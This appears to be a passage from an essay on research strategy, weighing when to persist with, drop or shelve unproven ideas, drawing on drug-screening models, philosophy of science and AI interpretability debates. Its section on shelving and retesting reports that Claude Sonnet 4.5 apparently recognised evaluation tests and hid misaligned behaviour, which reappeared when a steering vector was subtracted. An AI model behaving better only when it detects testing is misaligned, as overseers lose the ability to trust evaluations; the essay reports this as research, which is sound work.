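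Scannell and Bosley (2016) offer an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, using a mathematical model in which each molecule has a score on a screening test and a true value as a medicine. The correlation between the two is the test's *predictive validity*. At 1, the test ranks the molecules perfectly, and at 0 it is worthless. They varied this correlation and the number of molecules screened, then calculated what share of the chosen molecules would succeed.

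When good molecules are rare, a small gain in correlation can help more than screening many more molecules. Over much of the range studied, raising the correlation by 0.1, for example from 0.4 to 0.5, helped more than screening ten times as many molecules. In some cases it could make up for screening 100 times fewer. If the correlation is very low, even screening thousands of times as many molecules hardly helps, because the top scorers are mostly the ones that happen to suit the test.

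One good test can also beat several mediocre ones. The next table is for a case where a tenth of all molecules are good and each test passes the tenth that score highest on it.

| Tests in a row | Correlation of each test with the true outcome | Molecules screened for each good one found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |

The single test also selects a higher proportion of good molecules than either series of tests. In these calculations, the tests in each series are as closely correlated with each other as with the outcome.

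Adding a second test can even make the selection worse if that test agrees closely with the first but has little to do with the outcome, because molecules that pass both tend to excel at whatever artificial feature the tests share. The same can happen with repeated toy successes. Suppose 90% of the unsound ideas that passed the first toy test also pass a second, but only 70% of the sound ones do. A second success then lowers the chance that the idea is sound from 31% to 26%.

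Some people in the industry draw a different lesson, which is to fail fast. *Torching the Haystack* (2013) presents a model in which quickly dropping failing and marginal drugs shortens development, lowers its cost and frees resources for better candidates. That is sensible if early tests can identify the marginal drugs. Scannell and Bosley would accept faster and stricter decisions only if this doesn't noticeably reduce how well the decisions correlate with the final outcome.

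### Where the comparison with drugs holds

AI researchers also look for a few good ideas among many, using cheap tests before expensive ones. In both fields, people usually judge a test by whether the candidates it selects pass the next test, so they can miss that neither test predicts the final outcome. For example, reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders turned out to be a poor guide to how useful the autoencoders were.

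The finding about numbers matters more now that AI agents can test thousands of methods. *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (decodingbio) discusses why feeding AI data from poor biological models just produces more wrong answers per second. If a half-hour trial on a small model predicts little about large models, running a hundred times as many trials will mostly find methods that suit small models. Trials that predict better would be more useful, even if agents could run far fewer of them.

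Scannell and Bosley also suspect that when a laboratory model predicts well, it leads to a cure, and researchers move on to diseases for which they have only poor models. Something similar may happen in alignment research, where researchers could solve the problems that show up in small AI models and be left with those that don't, such as deliberate deception by very capable systems. This is a guess, and Scannell and Bosley's account of the drug industry is also a hypothesis.

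AI research differs from drug development in several ways. Drug companies can't give thousands of rejected molecules to patients to find out how many good ones they missed, so they can only guess at the correlation. AI researchers can sometimes measure it, and the correlations measured for choosing training data were encouragingly high. They can also repeat a test at several sizes and follow the trend, whereas testing a drug on more mice doesn't bring the test any closer to a trial in people.

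Unlike a molecule, a research idea can also improve after it fails, because somebody may fix the software, find better settings or replace the part that didn't work. An early failure is therefore weaker evidence against an idea than against a drug, and researchers can more easily make excuses for it.

Drug companies can check their early tests against clinical trials, which eventually show whether patients get better. Many alignment ideas have no agreed final test, so nobody can calculate how well a small experiment predicts the result.

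### Delay, people and the option to resume

The simple model includes only two choices, continuing or stopping for good. A researcher can also shelve an idea and return to it later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the immature version has failed its large test, leaving a 7.6% chance that the idea is sound. The software will be mature in a year, and she could then spend 1 unit on the decisive test and spend the 5 units on development only if the idea passes. By then, a sound idea will be worth 80 units instead of 100 because users will have had to wait.

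| Choice | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Stop for good | 0 |
| Continue immediately, without the decisive test | 2.6 |
| Shelve for a year, then test | 3.3 |
| Shelve for a year, spend 2 units rebuilding the team and its software, then test | 1.3 |

Shelving is the best choice if restarting doesn't reduce the gain, but a poor one if restarting reduces it by 2 units, so the decision depends on how much of the work will still be usable after the break. The year's delay itself reduces the gain by about 1.2 units, since testing a mature version today would gain 4.5 units if one were available.

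The algorithm in *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2014) pauses unpromising training runs without deleting them. It keeps estimating how each run would turn out and decides whether to resume a paused one or start a new one. A run that was paused because it started slowly can resume if the others do worse than expected. The method relies on saved copies of partly trained models. *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) describes this as a reasonable assumption because developers commonly save such copies anyway.

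*Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a recent version, also decides when to end the whole search. It subtracts a fixed penalty for each training step from the best score found. As in the Bayesian example, the penalty alone determines when to stop, and the user doesn't have to set a budget in advance. If the penalty is 0.01 of a point per step, one of the paper's rules will train for at most 100 more steps on average. With two existing methods for predicting training runs, this rule saved steps but ended with lower scores.

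Some ideas do nothing until a model has a necessary ability, so a researcher who considers only the next experiment would abandon them too soon. The researcher has to weigh the benefit of reaching that point against the resources needed to get there, allowing for the chance that the idea won't work at any scale.

Pausing a research team is harder than pausing a training run because staff may leave. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) studied American research staff whose laboratories had a break in funding from an R01, the main research grant of the National Institutes of Health. In laboratories with only one R01, staff earnings fell by 20% relative to comparable people, and more staff moved elsewhere. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, so even a brief interruption can break up a team.

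The study found no effect on employment in laboratories with several of these grants, presumably because they could pay people from another grant until the money returned. The same should apply to a research group that shelves one idea and moves its members to a related one. They stay employed and keep most of the relevant skills, although they will forget some details.

Companies seem to find it easier to stop a project when they have others. *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* used a European survey and found that firms that drop projects during development run more projects than firms that don't. It suggests that having more projects makes it easier to move resources and harder to ignore what else the money could fund. The survey can't show that having more projects causes better decisions, since both may come from better management.

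Business scholars use the term *real option* for the right to continue a project later without any duty to do so. It resembles a financial option, which lets its owner buy a share at a set price. The right to wait can be worth more when the outcome is more uncertain. A researcher could use this to justify never abandoning a failed idea.

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, explain that a series of investments isn't an option just because the investor could stop after each one. A financial option has a fixed price and an expiry date, so its owner knows when to give up. When a company explores a new field, it keeps discovering new things to try, which makes it less clear when to abandon the project. Research has the same problem, because almost every failure suggests another variant.

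A researcher who shelves an idea stops work on it altogether instead of continuing slowly. She keeps the code, data and settings usable, and writes down what would have to change before another test is worthwhile. For linear attention, the change could be software as mature as that for full attention. For debate, it could be a model that finds mistakes the judge misses. She can check for such a change without reviving the project, and if nothing has changed, another test of the same version would tell her little.

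## How long may an unproven idea be kept alive, and by whom?

In the 1960s and 1970s, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought scientists could reasonably stay with an idea through many failures, especially while it was young. Fellow philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that this permits anything unless it comes with a time limit. Some AI researchers now set themselves limits of a few weeks. Whether that is wise depends on how quickly experiments give results, how many other people are working on the idea, and how soon the researcher expects very advanced AI.

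### Progressive and degenerating programmes

*Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) proposed judging a series of theories instead of one theory at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that each such *research programme* has a hard core of central claims, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a belt of assumptions that connect the core with observations. When a prediction fails, supporters change the belt. For example, if a planet strays from its expected path, an astronomer can look for an unseen body pulling on it before giving up Newton's laws.

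A researcher does much the same when her idea loses a small test and she blames the learning rate or the size of the model. Lakatos considered this legitimate. He called a programme *progressive* if its new versions predicted things that earlier versions and rival programmes did not, and some of those predictions came true. He called it *degenerating* if the new versions predicted nothing new, or their predictions kept failing. Newton's programme was progressive partly because Halley used it to predict correctly when and where a comet would return.

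By this standard, the researcher may change the learning rate if she then correctly predicts how far her method will trail the baseline at the next size. If she only finds a new excuse after each run, her programme is degenerating, even if each excuse is plausible.

A degenerating research programme can still produce a lot of work. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. He solved one sub-problem after another and, in Lakatos's view, ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos warned that researchers can end up solving only problems they created themselves. Researchers competing to improve sparse autoencoders' reconstruction scores came close to doing this.

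Lakatos was lenient because he thought all theories are "born refuted", with unsolved problems from the start. He defended Niels Bohr for persisting with a model of the atom whose central claims contradicted each other. He also thought critics should be patient with young programmes, whose predictions may take decades to start succeeding. He accepted that a degenerating programme can recover.

### Feyerabend's objection

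Feyerabend saw a dilemma in this. If scientists and funders must drop degenerating programmes, they will kill some that would have recovered. But if scientists may continue for as long as they like, the standard rules nothing out, because any bad period could come before a recovery. Feyerabend had already made this argument in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, the volume Lakatos and Musgrave edited, which also includes Lakatos's own essay.

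Lakatos answered that a philosopher's job is to appraise programmes, not to tell scientists what to do. He thought people could stay with a degenerating programme if they publicly admitted which predictions had failed and where it had produced nothing new. In a 1971 essay he was stricter, writing that journals should refuse to publish them and foundations should refuse to fund them, which would leave them to persist mainly at their own expense.

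According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos never developed a full answer to Feyerabend's argument, although Feyerabend sent him drafts of it for six years. Lakatos's surviving letters contain only joking threats to demolish his friend.

One of Lakatos's own appraisals illustrates the danger of a strict limit. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, working closely with him, argued that the programme explaining IQ differences between groups by environment was degenerating compared with its rival, which explained them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported large IQ differences between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme overtook its rival.

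Lakatos's public score is still useful because it helps other people decide how to spend their own money and time. Someone testing an idea at increasing scales could publish each prediction before the run. A funder who sees six failed predictions in a row may still want to pay for a seventh run, but can't mistake the first six for progress.

### What is best for the field

In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a different reason for tolerating persistence. A community can do better if some members pursue the approach less likely to succeed, even when every member agrees that it is.

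Suppose ten groups are trying to solve a problem. Approach A has a 60% chance of being sound, and approach B has a 20% chance. If an approach is sound, each group working on it has an independent 50% chance of making it work. A group that wants the best chance of success will choose A, which gives it a 30% chance, compared with 10% for B.

| Groups on A | Groups on B | Chance that at least one group succeeds |
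|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 63.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 65.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 66.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 66.2% |

When all ten groups choose A, the tenth group adds almost nothing, because the other nine will almost certainly make A work if it is sound. The field does best when four of the groups work on B, even though each of those four would be three times as likely to succeed on A.

Kitcher pointed out that ambition can produce some of this division without anyone planning it. Suppose that when an approach works, the credit goes at random to one of the groups pursuing it. With ten groups on A, each has about a 6% chance of the credit, so a group gains by moving to B, where its chance is 10%. A second group would also gain by moving, but a third would not. After those two moves, the field's chance of success would be 65.8%, close to the best possible.

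This doesn't excuse every stubborn researcher. There may be 50 ideas as unlikely as B, and ten groups can't pursue them all. If most groups were already working on B, then by the same argument some of them should leave. The 5% threshold in the earlier example applied to an idea considered in isolation, but in Kitcher's model the value of working on an idea also depends on how many people already do. A group in this model can also work on B and still keep Lakatos's honest score, since it can openly say that B will probably fail.

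### The two-week rule

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which includes the kind of time limit that Lakatos never gave. The team applies it mainly to exploratory projects, in which researchers follow their curiosity. They set a time-box, a period of work fixed in advance, and ask every few days whether they have found anything interesting. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task that could show whether their finding is real, ideally with help from somebody outside the project.

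Nanda's team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if it shows no promise. Researchers who want to continue without a proxy task should set a second time limit and not extend it. The team allows more time where feedback is slower, as in developing new network designs. Nanda calls the two-week target aggressive.

A proxy task can be as simple as predicting how a certain change will affect a model's behaviour, so the rule is less harsh than it sounds. Researchers can also choose the task after they have found something. In one project, researchers compared a model trained to reason with the ordinary model it came from, and noticed that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders its work. They then used the ordinary model to write the text and the reasoning model only to signal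 when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

A group can also spend two weeks on one approach to a hard problem and the next two on another. The group would not count the switch as giving up on the problem.

The team claims that many researchers tend to persist too long with unproductive work. This is plausible, especially given how the team spent 2024, but the claim is based on experience rather than a count of cases, and giving up too early is harder to notice than persisting too long.

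The same post describes a project that a strict version of the rule might have stopped. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic supervised work that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two. The researchers eventually found a direction in a model's activity that seemed to represent its assistant persona. They then turned to practical questions, such as whether strengthening that direction would help the model resist jailbreaks. The DeepMind team accepts that looking for proxy tasks from the beginning might have led nowhere. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's team can safely relax the rule because they have early access to new models and very good judgement about what is interesting. This exception is hard to apply because most researchers would like to believe that their own judgement is very good.

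Whether two weeks is long enough to test an idea that needs scale depends on what result would justify continuing. The idea will almost always fail if it has to beat its baseline in that time, but two weeks may be plenty if it only has to improve as predicted from one small size to the next.

### Ngo's objection and Shah's answer

In the comments under the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to its emphasis on impact, comparative advantage and work that produces results within ten years. He expects such reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he wrote that it is almost impossible to identify a plan of impact in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the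 world before inventing them.

Ngo also thought that much of AI safety research had given up on understanding intelligence at a fundamental level. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so people who think they can succeed that way should generally favour it. He listed several methods that he thought could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring a model's written reasoning.

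Ngo replied that he didn't think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. But he doubted that engineering work reliably helps, since it can also do harm. He preferred scientific work whose success people could recognise in advance. Shah agreed that engineering work could do harm, but expected it to reduce the risk substantially on balance. He also said that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people would call science.

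Newton and Darwin show that great work can begin without a plan for impact, but because of survivorship bias we can't infer from them how often such work succeeds. Ngo's argument is stronger against demanding a plan than against demanding a test. Darwin could not have foreseen what biologists would do with natural selection, but he spent about 20 years checking it against evidence before publishing. Adam Scholl makes a similar distinction in another discussion. His impression is that most important work of this kind has involved empirical feedback somehow, but he finds it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying they relied on immediate feedback from the systems of their day.

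A test that measures only practical success can still favour the wrong work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods take more effort than the simple methods they compete with, so the work that survives is what wins the comparison rather than what produces understanding. The DeepMind team answers that proxy tasks, such as uncovering a model's hidden goal, can measure understanding too.

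Part of the dispute concerns how many people already do each kind of work, as in Kitcher's model. The DeepMind team agrees that some of the field should pursue curiosity-driven research, but expects too many people to choose it because they enjoy it. Ngo thinks too few are trying to do fundamental science. The DeepMind team says it is hard to tell whether the ambitious version of interpretability is overcrowded, so a survey of what researchers work on would help more than further examples from the history of science.

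### Toy models or large models?

AI safety researchers had a similar disagreement in 2021 about where to test ideas. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers practise on existing models that could outperform people at some task. One example was getting GPT-3 to give the best health advice it could, even though the people training it might understand less about illness than it did.

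A commenter thought Cotra had overlooked toy models. Researchers could build a small model of "inaccessible information", meaning things an AI system knows but people can't easily check, and look for ways to extract it. The commenter considered such work about equally valuable and much cheaper, and said that Sutton, among other leading researchers, thought the field undervalued it. (So the author of "The Bitter Lesson" apparently had nothing against small experiments.)

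Cotra replied that people generally learn more by practising on something as close as possible to the real thing. Some long-term solutions might depend on details of how large models behave, and she thought methods demonstrated at scale were more likely to keep working on superintelligent systems. She agreed that a toy setting sometimes makes sense because large models are slow and expensive.

The commenter then suggested using both toy models and large experiments. Many factors affect the result of a large experiment, so a method may succeed for reasons unrelated to the idea behind it. A toy model makes it easier to isolate the cause. A typical machine-learning paper therefore starts with an intuition, demonstrates it in a simple model, and then looks for the effect in real data.

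Later results support the commenter's combination. Gradient routing started on handwritten digits and has since worked in much larger models. Tests on artificial data with known features exposed weaknesses in sparse autoencoders that tests on real models had missed. But OpenAI needed realistic tasks to discover how little its alignment documents changed a model's behaviour. In 2025 the DeepMind team took a position close to Cotra's. It accepts projects on toy models and tiny language models, but holds them to a higher standard because they may only reveal quirks that don't carry over.

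### How expected timelines change the wait

A safety idea may be useless if it is ready only after advanced AI arrives, so researchers who expect advanced AI soon have less time to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quick idea takes two years and is worth 20 units, while a slow one takes eight years and is worth 100, and that each is worth nothing unless it is ready before advanced AI arrives.

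| Chance each year that advanced AI arrives | Average value of the quick idea | Average value of the slow idea |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.2 | 43.0 |
| 30% | 9.8 | 5.8 |

The slow idea is much better at 10% a year, but the quick one is much better at 30%. By the same reasoning, the DeepMind team thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely enough within two to five years to particularly value work that produces results in that time. The team would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually comes in shorter steps.

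But the table assumes that both ideas will work on whatever systems arrive. If the quick idea has only a 50% chance of still applying, its value in the second row falls to 4.9, below the slow idea's 5.8. When models change quickly, a result that depends on the details of one model can become obsolete, as happened with steering vectors when Google updated Gemini 1.5. A proof about the rules of debate doesn't become obsolete in this way, though its assumptions may not fit real models.

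The same short timeline can favour work on today's models or work that doesn't depend on them, depending on what kind of system people expect. The DeepMind team expects that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will be fairly similar to current language models, which makes current models good to practise on. Someone who expects a new kind of system to arrive first has more reason to prefer general theory. The team agrees but adds that it is also hard to know which theory would carry over to such a system.

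AI agents could also shorten the research itself. If they halved the time both ideas take, the slow idea would be worth 24 units at 30% a year and the quick one 14. This is a reason to start some slow work now, so that agents have something to continue, but only if they can do that kind of research well. So far they have done best where they could score each attempt automatically, which is rarely possible with theory.

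### Shelving and retesting

Fast progress also makes it more attractive to shelve an idea, because one that needs a more capable model may have to wait only a year or two. In a 2023 talk, Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, recommended reading "this idea does not work" as "this idea does not work yet". Experiments with language models depend on the best model available, which keeps changing, whereas in most sciences an experiment that fails today will fail in the same way three years later. He advised researchers to keep failed experiments easy to rerun and to try them again when a new model comes out.

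Research on models that recognise tests illustrates the benefit of waiting. People had predicted for years that a model might notice it was being tested and behave better, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that hardly any clear cases existed before 2025. Then Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Subtracting the vector might have made the model behave worse for some other reason, though the DeepMind team doubts it. The researchers had made the vector from a single pair of prompts, so someone who had shelved the problem in 2022 would probably have lost little.

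"Not yet" can also become a permanent excuse. To prevent this, a researcher who shelves an idea should record not only what would have to change but also why it failed and when to test it again. Records for three ideas might look like this:

| Idea | Why it failed or stalled | What would have to change | When to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI agents' training method, tried on Claude Sonnet 4** | The model's preferences were too weak, perhaps because of the prompt | A prompt that lets the model reason before it chooses | Immediately |
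| **BiDPO steering in Gemini** | Putting examples in the prompt worked better | A fault that prompting and fine-tuning can't fix | When a developer finds such a fault |
| **Detecting deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words** | Nobody knows what capable models of this kind will look like | A capable model that reasons this way | When researchers first get access to one |

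The DeepMind team considers the last of these problems extremely important but recommends waiting to work on it. For the Sonnet 4 trial, filling in the record gives a reason not to shelve the method yet, because a new prompt is very easy to try.

Retesting an idea many times can also produce a false success. If a worthless idea has a 5% chance of passing by luck each time, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tests. The researcher should decide beforehand what result would count as a success, and repeat any successful test before restarting the project. She should also set an expiry date or a maximum number of retests, after which she deletes the record.

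Someone other than the idea's originator may be better placed to make these checks, because the originator will be tempted to treat every new model as a reason to revive it. A laboratory or funder could keep a shared list of unproven ideas, and AI agents could rerun the experiments if the original team left working code. If agents cost as little as those in Anthropic's August study, a field could afford to keep checking many ideas that nobody should spend a career on.
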